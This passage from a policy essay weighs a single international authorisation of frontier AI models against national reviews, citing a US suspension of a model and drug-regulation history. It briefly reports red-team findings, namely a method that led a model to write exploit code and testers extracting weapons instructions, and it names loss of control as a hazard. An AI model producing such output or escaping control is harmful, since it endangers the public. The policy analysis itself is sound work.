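The 18-day suspension caused less disruption than its length suggests. The models were three days old when they went offline, so few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models kept working. An order against a model in use for a year would have done far more damage. De Mooy points out that any organisation that builds on a frontier model now depends on a supplier that a government can switch off without published criteria.

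It is hard to judge whether the order was justified, because most of the technical account comes from Anthropic. The company says the Amazon method only led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It tested eight other models, including weaker Claude models, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could find elsewhere any ability the order removed. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had been in a public quarrel with Anthropic since March and that some would call the order retaliation, but his argument that the government needs a proper procedure does not depend on that being true.

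The legal basis is also in doubt. American export law restricts giving controlled technology to foreigners, even on American soil. But when somebody abroad types a question to a model on an American server, the model never leaves the country. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* that questions whether this is an export. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the question is still open and a future administration could try to use the power again.

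Anthropic got its models back by working with the American government to train a new filter. The filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It applies to users everywhere, so a programmer in Lisbon now gets a more cautious model because of a negotiation in which Portugal had no part.

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's filters in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal method of defeating the filters. British users lost access on 12 June along with everyone else, and there is no indication in the published accounts that Washington consulted the Institute first.

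A receiving state could partly protect itself by making sure its hospitals and ministries can switch to another developer's model, ideally from a different country, or to published weights they run themselves. An organisation can keep using weights it already holds whatever a foreign government orders, so countries without their own frontier model have a further reason to resist a common decision against publishing weights.

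Both Anthropic and Rasser concluded that the United States needs a better procedure. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Rasser proposes a new agency to review models, with legal powers for emergencies and eventually mutual recognition among allies, which would give allied governments some of the standing they lacked in June. Anthropic has meanwhile promised designated American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Within three months, it decided to release Mythos 5.1 without a British test. No published evidence connects that decision with the promises, but the American government's access grew while that of Britain, the leading foreign tester, shrank.

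## The argument for one authorisation valid in every state

The argument for replacing national controls on AI models with a single authorisation has four premises:

1. The gravest hazards of a model are the same wherever it runs.
2. These hazards cross borders, so one state's refusal does not protect it from another's approval.
3. Repeated review uses scarce evaluators and delays useful models.
4. States without evaluators would otherwise have no real check at all.

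Therefore, one competent decision should bind every state.

### Hazards that all states share

The most serious hazards come from a model's weights, so they are largely the same everywhere, although the damage from hacking also depends on each state's systems. A single examination may still fail to measure a shared hazard correctly. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework that focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

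The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify. Outsiders can check, now or soon, how much compute a developer used, where its training data came from and whether it ran its declared safety tests. An international body could therefore more reliably confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests than certify that the model is safe. Thirty national teams would face the same limit, so it is not a reason to prefer separate approvals.

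Refusing a model does little to protect a state from people who use it elsewhere. If Portugal refuses a model that writes working attack code and Spain approves it, criminals in Spain can use it against Portuguese hospitals. But the refusal still keeps the model out of Portuguese clinics and schools, where a bad answer mainly harms the patient or pupil. So the claim that harm crosses borders holds for weapons and hacking but mostly not for poor medical advice. A single authorisation that also covered medical advice would need another justification, such as saving time and expertise.

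### What separate approvals cost in delay

For more than fifty years, researchers have measured the delay between countries' approvals of medicines. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a drug worked before a company could sell it. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that over the next decade nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. Britain still led between 1977 and 1987, when it was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41, according to *The drug lag* (1989). American patients waited an average of 2.9 years longer for cancer drugs.

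These studies measured the harm from having a stricter regulator, which differs from the harm from having two. A single transatlantic authorisation would have ended the American lag only if the common body had worked at the British pace. If it had worked at the American pace, British patients would have waited too.

Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, judged that Britain had done better than the United States by combining permissive approval with more rigorous monitoring after sale. Britain suffered more harm from new drugs because it had more of them, but that harm was a tiny part of the total harm from drugs, and British patients gained from getting useful drugs sooner. Wardell acknowledged that there were few data for measuring the benefits.

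Separate approvals do have a drawback, as recent figures show. Drug companies usually apply first where they expect to earn most, and apply in smaller markets much later or never. The waiting times below come from the *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026), published by the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. They are the median gap between a company's first application anywhere and its application to each authority, for new drugs approved in 2025. The approval rates come from a study, described by RAPS, that followed 241 drugs approved by the American or European regulator between 2014 and 2018.

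| Authority | Wait before the company applies | Share of the 241 drugs approved by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 98% |
| EU | 69 days | 85% |
| Switzerland | 569 days | Not studied |
| Canada | 670 days | 71% |
| Australia | 700 days | 63% |
| Japan | 807 days | 49% |

Slow review explains little of this delay. The Swiss procedure took 413 days in 2025, compared with 448 at the EMA. But companies applied to Swissmedic 362 days later than to the EMA, and Swiss approval came 212 days later.

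Some drugs approved in one country never reach another. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* reports that Japan's median wait for children's cancer drugs already approved in the United States fell from 48.9 months to 21.1. That median counts only the drugs that Japan eventually approved, and many of the newer US-approved drugs still had no Japanese approval after two years.

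A single authorisation ends this queue for approval, because one application covers every market. This is the strongest argument about delay for small states. A single authorisation doesn't guarantee supply, as the uneven availability of medicines within the EU shows, but it removes one reason for a company to leave a small country until last.

### Britain outside the EU system

Britain is the closest thing to an experiment, because it left a single authorisation system. Its regulator, the MHRA, has made its own decisions on new medicines since January 2021. *Evaluating the impact of Brexit on the pharmaceutical industry* records an industry spokesman's prediction, made before the split, that British patients would get new drugs 12 to 24 months later than if the country had stayed.

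The measured gap is much smaller. In *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK*, Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues found that the MHRA's approvals between 2021 and 2024 lagged by 7.9 months and the EMA's by 5.3 months. Their statistical model, which compares how the two agencies' lags changed after Brexit, gives a larger difference, with British times 114% longer. But the MHRA approved 99 new active substances, against 127 at the EMA, so the average may leave out drugs that never reached Britain. According to Imperial College London, two companies whose drugs reached the EU first in 2021 said they had waited for EU approval before applying in Britain.

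Britain kept the gap small by using other regulators' work. Jallow and colleagues found that 63% of the MHRA's approvals relied on EU decisions and another 10% on decisions made elsewhere. In January 2024 the agency replaced its EU reliance route with the *International Recognition Procedure*, which uses approvals from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. Straightforward applications get a decision within 60 days, and harder ones, such as those for drugs that the first regulator approved only conditionally, within 110. Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance, because the MHRA keeps the final decision (Eglovitch, 2024, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*).

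In September 2026, the two recognition routes took a median of 60 and 109 days, compared with 200 for a full national review of an established medicine (MHRA, 2026). The national review of new active substances took a median of 86 days, less than the slower recognition route, though one month's median may come from very few applications.

Relying on another regulator's approval also takes staff. At the end of 2023 the MHRA had 1,167 overdue national applications. Decisions that relied on an EU approval were taking an average of 195 days instead of the statutory 67, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*. The agency cleared the backlog within a year.

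Britain has sometimes been faster than the EU. Hofer, Criscuolo and colleagues (2022) note in *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* that it authorised the first two Covid-19 vaccines 19 and 30 days earlier. It used an emergency power that EU law also gave to every member state, so the earlier approvals were not a result of leaving the EU system.

Joint review provides better evidence. In Project Orbis, which the US regulator leads, several authorities examine the same cancer drug at once and each makes its own decision. Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025), in *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit*, looked at 21 drugs that Britain approved through Orbis or a similar scheme among medium-sized regulators. On average, Britain approved them 54 days before the EMA did.

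The British record therefore supports shared assessment much more than a duty to accept the result, since Britain got most of the savings and kept its own decision. But for AI, even a lag of two or three months is a serious drawback. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5, so a state that far behind would keep approving models that their developers had just replaced.

### Who can test a frontier model

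Very few governments can examine a frontier model properly. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and have got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The institute's public trends report draws on two years of tests in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

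The American government's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that British testers found and none that the American centre found.

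Splitting this expertise thirty ways would also make the tests worse. In July the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how well a model can hack (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Thirty low-budget tests could therefore all miss an ability that one better-funded test would find.

National institutes have some experience working together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. That November ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, formed an international network of institutes. In one joint exercise, its members tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside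 English. These exercises compared testing methods and did not decide whether anyone could release a model.

The survey by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that most governments are far from being able to assess a frontier model themselves. If Barbados had to decide alone whether to approve a new one, its officials would probably have to rely on the developer's claims about it.

But Barbados could rely on British test results without any duty to agree with them, so its lack of testers does not by itself show that a common decision should bind it. An international body would also save Barbadian officials work, because its decision could take effect without any action by them. Even copying another regulator's approval kept the MHRA busy for months. And a body that controlled entry to thirty markets could insist on seeing every model, whereas Britain tests only those that developers submit.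 Barbados could have both advantages even if states with good testers kept making their own decisions.

### One error, one target and one definition of safety

If a common authorisation is mistaken, the mistake affects every state. Its defenders can reply that national approvals offer less protection against this than they seem to, because states that rely on the same report share its mistakes, as aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Only states that run their own tests provide an independent check, and few states can run them.

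Monitoring can also limit the damage. Wardell's comparison suggests that quick approval can work when monitoring after sale is rigorous, and a developer can switch off an online model within hours. This reply is much weaker for models with published weights and for hazards where the first failure would be catastrophic. Khan notes that holding a company liable afterwards does not undo the harm.

A dominant state could also capture the body, as the American centre shows. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reports that the centre still had no permanent leader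 by November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If an international body depended on one government for its money or premises, that government could interfere in the same way, and this would affect all thirty states.

Developers can also influence the rules less visibly, through the tests. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so they help write the test methods and supply many of the measurements. Khan argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by the industry is "in effect, an industry regime", and that common standards make it easier for companies to shape a single set of rules.

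Khan's remedies would suit an international body too. It should publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and write the final version itself. Staff who came from AI companies should not handle their former employers' models, and should wait before returning to the industry. Since there are only about five frontier developers, officials could also run the tests themselves instead of relying on auditors paid by the developers.

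If thirty governments jointly funded and ran the body, it would be harder for one president to redirect than a small office in his own Commerce Department. But if the body became the only tester, nobody could tell when its tests had become too easy. The American centre's weakness is visible partly because British testers keep finding what it does not report. Even under a single authorisation, national institutes should continue testing models and publishing the results.

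A licence meant to prevent catastrophes could also override local laws on other subjects. OpenAI's framework would replace American state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". Khan points out that the framework's idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harms, and expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins. Also, if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests existed, neither would protect anyone in the meantime.

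The usual reply is to limit what the authorisation covers. A treaty could list the hazards that the body assesses and provide that its approval has no effect on any other law. Italy could then still order a developer to stop misusing personal data, even if the body had found the model safe. States could also keep each existing rule until the body was ready to enforce its replacement. These limits would work reasonably well, but a developer with one approval for catastrophic risk would still face thirty sets of privacy and consumer law.

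### Binding refusal and binding permission

The argument so far does not distinguish between the body's approvals and its refusals. Hazards that cross borders are a strong reason to make its refusals binding, but only a weak reason to do the same for its approvals.

Suppose the body finds that a model gives real help in making a pathogen. If each state decides for itself, a single approval exposes all thirty. If each state independently had a 5% chance of approving the model by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would be 79%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic party decides for the rest because any one of them can act alone. No state can protect itself by refusing, so each has a reason to give up its freedom to approve in exchange for the others doing the same.

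Suppose the body finds the model safe and Barbados refuses it anyway. Barbadians lose a useful service and the developer loses a small market, but Norway is no less safe than before. The refusal may do little to protect Barbados against pathogens, but that is no reason for other states to overrule it, and Barbados may have other grounds for refusing. A refusal could sometimes harm other countries. If the model is good at finding and repairing software flaws, a state without it may have weaker networks, which attackers could use to reach other countries. The state could often reduce that risk with other security tools.

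The case for binding permission has to rest mainly on savings in time and expertise, and Britain got much of those savings through reliance. Binding permission would also give developers predictability, protect them from refusals like the one Gulfstream suspected in Canada, and keep small states from being served last. These benefits are real, but they mostly concern trade. Governments that want them can bargain for them as they do over other goods, without presenting them as a condition of safety.

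A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than wrong permission to publish a model's weights. The body can test a refused model again and approve it later, although the delay does harm, as it did to American patients who waited years for cancer drugs. Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so the case for a binding refusal is strongest for them.

The difference matters more if a missed deadline counts as approval. Under OpenAI's framework, the American centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest just when the centre was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In a treaty that made permission binding, the same rule would mean that a missed deadline at one overloaded office opened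 thirty markets. If only refusals were binding, a missed deadline would return the decision to the states, and some of them could still refuse.

However, a binding refusal only covers its signatories. If the United States stays outside, a model that only Americans may use can still harm all thirty members, just as a model approved in Spain could harm Portugal. Losing thirty markets might or might not persuade a developer to add safeguards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a few companies have the computing power for frontier AI, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. If the governments that host those companies and factories joined, a common refusal would protect people far better than one backed only by thirty states that are only customers.

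## The argument for letting each state decide

Suppose the thirty states have agreed that none of them may admit a model the international body has refused. They still have to settle what happens when the body approves a model and one of them does not want it. The argument for letting that state refuse has four premises:

1. People who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it.
2. Local conditions change both the risk and the benefit.
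3. Any single reviewer makes mistakes, and an independent second review catches some of them.
4. States will not join a regime that takes this decision away from them.

Each premise is a separate reason for the conclusion, so the argument could survive the loss of one or two of them.

### Who accepts the risk

If a model gives bad medical advice in Lisbon, Portuguese patients suffer. Portuguese voters can remove the government that approved the model, but they can't remove the staff of an international body or the other twenty-nine governments.

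The Basel Convention of 1989 already applies this principle to trade in hazardous waste. An exporting state must notify the importing state and wait for its written consent, which the importing state can refuse without proving that the waste would hurt anyone. That is a much stronger right than an EU state has over a centrally authorised medicine.

One objection is that a government's consent is not the consent of the people at risk. If the Portuguese government refuses approval, a Portuguese doctor who has weighed the dangers and wants the model can't use it. This is a good objection where the only person at risk is the user, but it favours leaving the choice to individuals rather than to an international body. Where a user can harm others, the user can't consent for them, so a public authority has to decide.

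A second objection is that Portugal would have a vote in the body that issues a single authorisation. But with one vote in thirty it could easily be outvoted, and Norway and Iceland have no vote at all on the EU's final decisions about medicines. Whether a vote is enough depends on where the harm falls. The other governments have little at stake in the safety of Portuguese patients, so they have little claim to overrule Portugal about it. But if a model helps people make pathogens, Portugal is at risk from Spain's approval as well as its own, and it has a say in Spain's approval only if a common body decides. The principle of consent therefore supports national control over harms that stay in one country and a common decision about harms that cross borders.

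The principle is even harder to apply to published weights. They reach every country at once, so on a strict reading every country would have to agree, and Barbados could stop a developer from publishing in Norway. That refusal would hurt governments that want open models to build up their own capacity, and they would not have consented to it either.

Consent also means little without information. A government that knows only what the developer has told it can hardly judge whether to accept a risk, and few governments have their own examiners. The Basel Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring the exporting side to describe the waste. An AI treaty could require the body to send its full test report to every member before a model enters their markets, although officials would still need some expertise to read it.

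### What differs from place to place

Doctors still prescribe thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around 1960, for some cancers and for complications of leprosy. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) describes monitoring schemes that successfully keep pregnant women from taking it. In Brazil, where leprosy is still common, some patients share their tablets with people who don't know the danger, and more children have been born with the same defects. Brazil therefore has both more to gain and more to lose from the same drug than countries where leprosy is rare.

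Similarly, a medical AI model that is wrong one time in twenty might be worse than a Norwegian family doctor but much better than nothing in a district with no doctor. Risk can also vary by place, as with the hospitals that have outdated software.

But medicines regulators rarely disagree for reasons of this kind. The EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each have a scheme that gives extra help to promising drugs early in development. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) examines 151 products whose developers had applied to both schemes by the end of 2020. The agencies reached different decisions on 58 of them.

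| Reason for the different answers | Products |
|---|---|
| Officials interpreted the same data differently | 34 |
| The schemes had different rules | 13 |
| The agencies received different data | 7 |
| Different treatments were already available in each region | 4 |

Only the last row is about local conditions. The EU and the United States are rich and have similar health services, so the figure probably understates how much conditions differ between, say, Norway and Ethiopia.

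Japan's regulator looks for local differences more deliberately. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 cancer drugs that Japan approved on the same main trials as the FDA. For eight of them, Japan's regulator based its decision on a different group of patients than the FDA did, because it used analyses restricted to Japan. Since Japan approved all 11, the study can't show whether a local analysis ever changed the decision.

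The 34 cases in which officials read the same data differently may still reflect local differences in how much uncertainty a society will tolerate. Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, concludes that "regulatory culture", as well as data, may influence decisions. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is an example. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, in the hope that patients would benefit. According to Lau and Seifert (2025) in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the EMA thought the link between amyloid and patients' symptoms was unproven and worried about side effects in the brain. The agencies disagreed about how much risk to accept on behalf of people with few other treatments, and another laboratory test would not have settled that.

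Differing attitudes to risk are a better reason for separate decisions than differences in hospitals or language, because the body could write those into the terms of a common approval. But they don't show that the decisions must be national. The 27 EU states accept one answer to such questions, although Danes and Greeks presumably differ in their attitude to risk too.

### The American refusal of thalidomide

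The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960 the American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had been at the agency for one month, reviewed the application and found it "just too positive", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

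Under the law at the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept returning the file as incomplete, despite heavy pressure from Merrell. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in patients and possible effects in pregnancy. John Swann, an FDA historian, told The World (2013) that the company's evidence "looked more like testimonials" than science. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified thalidomide as the cause of the birth defects. Germany had more than 2,500 cases and the United States had 17, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

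Even those 17 show that the refusal did not keep the drug from every patient. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors while its application was pending. About 20,000 patients took them in what the company called trials. A developer could similarly get round a national refusal of an AI model by running a large early-access programme.

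Kelsey's refusal protected Americans because thalidomide harmed only the patients who took it and their children. If the United States had been bound by the decisions of the countries already selling the drug, American pharmacies would have sold it too. But the case is weaker evidence for a second review than it seems, because neither Britain nor West Germany required officials to approve a drug's safety before sale, so Kelsey's was the first serious review. The American refusal was also not certain. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who investigated the German cases, was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug for general sale.

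Kelsey also benefited from other countries' experience, since the decisive evidence came from mothers in places that had allowed the drug. States that wait can learn from earlier adopters and avoid errors that no reviewer would have found before release. For online AI models, a wait of a few weeks might be enough. But some states have to go first, and a system in which the same ones always did would be hard to justify.

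The case also shows why the second reviewer needs different tests. Mice, the usual laboratory animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys. If Kelsey had asked Merrell only to repeat the standard mouse tests, the results might well have reassured her.

### How often two agencies disagree

The European and American drug regulators, the EMA and the FDA, now usually reach the same decision. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. They agreed on 91% of their first decisions and on 98% after companies had resubmitted or asked for a re-examination. Only two drugs, one for infertility and one for a muscle-wasting disease, ended up with European but not American approval, according to *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just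 About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019). When the agencies differed, it was mostly because they disagreed about whether the drug worked or because they had received different data.

Two agencies that approve most applications will often agree, whatever their skill. If each approved 95% of applications at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. A supporter of single authorisation would therefore go too far in concluding from the frequent agreement between the EMA and the FDA that the second review was nearly always wasted. According to the EMA, the two agencies have also cooperated closely since 2003 through joint working groups, and officials from both wrote the study together. Their agreement may partly reflect shared habits, which would also lead them to make the same mistakes.

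Agreement is much lower when the evidence is limited. Hanaizi and colleagues found agreement on 62% of the 151 early-development requests, compared with about half expected by chance. They expect such disagreement because officials have to guess from preliminary data whether a drug will help patients. AI evaluators are in a similar position, because their tests are new and there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers. They would probably disagree more often than drug regulators do over finished applications, so a second review would have more chances to catch errors but also to add them.

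Canada's record suggests that second reviews sometimes catch errors. Between December 2015 and December 2022 Health Canada considered 272 new active substances, and Lexchin found 15 that the agency rejected or whose makers withdrew their applications. The FDA approved seven of the 15. Two of the seven later left the American market: the weight-loss drug lorcaserin, after a trial suggested a risk of cancer, and the cancer drug panobinostat. Their makers had abandoned the Canadian applications 32 and 71 months earlier. Health Canada published few details, so its doubts may have differed from those that ended the drugs' American sales.

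Second reviewers also refuse useful drugs. The EMA rejected lecanemab, another Alzheimer's treatment, then reversed that decision in November 2024 after a re-examination. According to Lau and Seifert, Europe approved bulevirtide, a treatment for a severe form of hepatitis, in 2020. The FDA later declined to approve it because of concerns about its manufacture and delivery, but did not ask for more data on safety or efficacy.

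Most second reviews in medicine are not strictly independent. Kim and colleagues studied 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved first, through its fast route for promising drugs, between 2019 and 2023. Regulators that approved them later mostly relied on the same main trials (24 of 28 cases at the EMA, 16 of 18 in Australia and 11 of 15 in Japan). The EMA did gain something by waiting, since in 21 of its 24 cases it used a different data cut-off date, usually months later.

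It also took a median of 419 days, against 214 for the FDA's review of the same drugs. Five Australian approvals matched the FDA's analysis on every point that Kim and colleagues compared, yet took a median of 394 days, no quicker than the rest. This small sample suggests that patients can wait through a full second review that reaches the same conclusions as the first.

### An illustration with invented numbers

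Nobody knows how often reviewers of frontier models make mistakes, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the international reviewer and the reviewers in five states each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones. Unless stated otherwise in the table, each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the others'.

| Who must approve | Dangerous model enters a given state | Dangerous model enters at least one state | Safe model enters a given state | Safe model enters all five |
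|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body alone | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Each state alone | 10% | 41% | 90% | 59% |
| The body and the state | 1% | 4.1% | 81% | 53% |
| The body and the state, with identical errors | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

When the body and a state must both approve, a dangerous model has a 1% chance of entering that state, because each misses it 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five states misses it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the body must miss it too, so the chance that it enters at least one state is 10% of 41%, or 4.1%. A safe model enters all five states only if the body and all five states correctly approve it, which has a 53% chance (0.9⁶).

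In any one state, adding the national review lowers the chance of admitting a dangerous model by nine percentage points, but it lowers the chance of admitting a safe one by the same amount. If one submitted model in a hundred is dangerous, the review is worthwhile only if admitting a dangerous model does more than 99 times as much harm as admitting a safe one does good. That is plausible for a model that sets drug doses in hospitals, but probably not for one that helps with homework. A state can also reconsider if it wrongly refuses a safe model, which reduces the loss.

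National review helps most against harms that stay where people use the model, because a state is then at risk only if the model enters that state, and national review cuts the chance of that by 90%. It helps least against harms that spread, such as an epidemic, because every state is at risk if the model enters any of them. National review then cuts the risk only from 10% to 4.1%, and the benefit shrinks as more states join. With thirty states, a dangerous model enters at least one of them 9.6% of the time, almost as often as when the international body decides alone. Each state still loses nine percentage points of access to safe models, and a safe model reaches all thirty less than 4% of the time.

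In the last row of the table, the states reuse the body's tests and repeat its mistakes, as aviation authorities that had relied on the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The safety gain then disappears, and national review adds only delay. Even if just one of the five states always follows the body, any dangerous model the body misses will enter that state. The chance of release somewhere is then back to 10%, and the protection against harms that spread is lost. The other four states still face only a tenth of the risk they faced before from harms that stay local.

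Even reviewers with entirely separate tests don't make fully independent errors, because some dangers are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half of dangerous models are easy to catch and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but 1.6% of dangerous models get past both a given state and the body, rather than the 1% that would if their errors were independent.

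This premise also doesn't show, by itself, that the second review has to be national. The international body could appoint two teams and approve a model only if both cleared it. With the same error rates, there would be a 1% chance of a dangerous model being released anywhere, which is far better protection against harms that spread. But two teams with the same employer and budget would probably share more blind spots than institutes in London and Tokyo, and neither team is likely to notice problems in Amharic that an Ethiopian examiner would.

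### Whether states would join without it

The prediction that states would refuse to join matters because a treaty protects nobody if too few states sign it, but even if correct, it would not show that governments decide well. Recent events lend the prediction some support. At Shenzhen, Donald Trump rejected "globalist" regulation of AI, the UN's envoy promised that the UN framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and none of this autumn's pledges lets an outside body decide on a release.

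States have also taken such powers back. The EU authorises genetically modified crops centrally, and for years governments fought over each crop. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that a member state could ban growing an authorised crop on its own territory without having to dispute the scientific assessment. Nineteen of the 28 members soon did so for all or part of their land.

But governments do give up control over entry when they gain enough in return. Thirty countries have done so for new medicines, although they kept control over prices and a few moral questions. The Chicago Convention on aviation requires less. It lets a state depart from an international standard if it notifies ICAO, which is one reason almost every country belongs. The premise is therefore too strong. Small states without examiners might well give up the decision in return for a good assessment and guaranteed access,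 particularly if they could suspend a model in an emergency.

The states that the body needs most are in a different position. A government whose country has a frontier developer gains little from somebody else's tests, and has a valuable company to protect. A binding refusal by the body would take away the power such a government would least like to lose, which is the power to approve its own company's model anyway.

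In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, but its treaty exempts any member that objects in time. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, but left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Most other whaling countries stopped, and whales could survive hunting by the few that didn't. A single objection could defeat an AI treaty with the same exemption, if the objecting state then let its developer publish the weights of a model that gives real help in making a pathogen.

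## Designs that divide the decision

An international body and its members could split the decision on release in five ways. Some come from published AI proposals and others from medicines and aviation, and no government has tried any of them on frontier models. One is an AI treaty that lets members opt out of approvals but not of bans. The whaling treaty, by contrast, let members opt out of a ban, which is why Norway could go on whaling.

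One example can illustrate all five. An American developer finishes a model that finds security flaws in software better than its predecessor. The international body tests the model, finds that it gives no real help with pathogens, fails to get past its refusals to help with hacking, and clears it. Britain, which has strong testers, then finds a way past those refusals. Barbados has no testers and wants the model for its clinics, some of which run old software. China has its own frontier developers, who would gain from any delay to an American competitor. The example optimistically assumes that all four governments have signed the treaty. Three months after release, the developer connects the model to new tools.

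### Refusals bind, approvals do not

Under this rule, no member, including the developer's home state, may allow the release of a model that the body has refused. If the body approves a model, each state may still keep it out. The EU's rule on growing genetically modified crops is close to this.

Several AI proposals come close to dividing the deployment decision. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems and restrict how widely developers deploy them, but would leave other issues to individual countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give a network of national safety institutes the authority to pause development. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a narrow binding agreement on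 loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, with deployment rules left to each state. A power to refuse a release would be one way to enforce that agreement.

In the example, Britain can keep the model out until the developer repairs the hole, without having to convince anyone. Barbados can admit the model without testing it. China can refuse it for any reason, in which case the developer loses that market. Nobody can appeal against these refusals. Britain can also send its finding to the body and ask it to reopen the clearance. If the body then refuses the model, both Barbadian clinics and American users lose it.

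China's influence would matter most at that point. If governments voted on refusals, China could look for allies to block an American model everywhere, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. It would be safer to let a neutral technical panel decide, and the developer should be able to ask a second team to re-examine the model.

The number of refusals would also depend on which models the body reviews. Stauffacher suggests a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, together with demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. Scholefield and colleagues collected thresholds from other proposals, which range from 10^21 to 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be above all of those and below Stauffacher's. Governments would give up less under his higher threshold, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability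 requires.

Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless they also get access to the technology, for example through shared regional computing centres and help in adapting open models. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promised peaceful technology in return for restrictions. Many poorer countries think the nuclear states have not kept that promise. Barbados would have good reason to ask for such help before agreeing that the body could refuse a model Barbados wanted.

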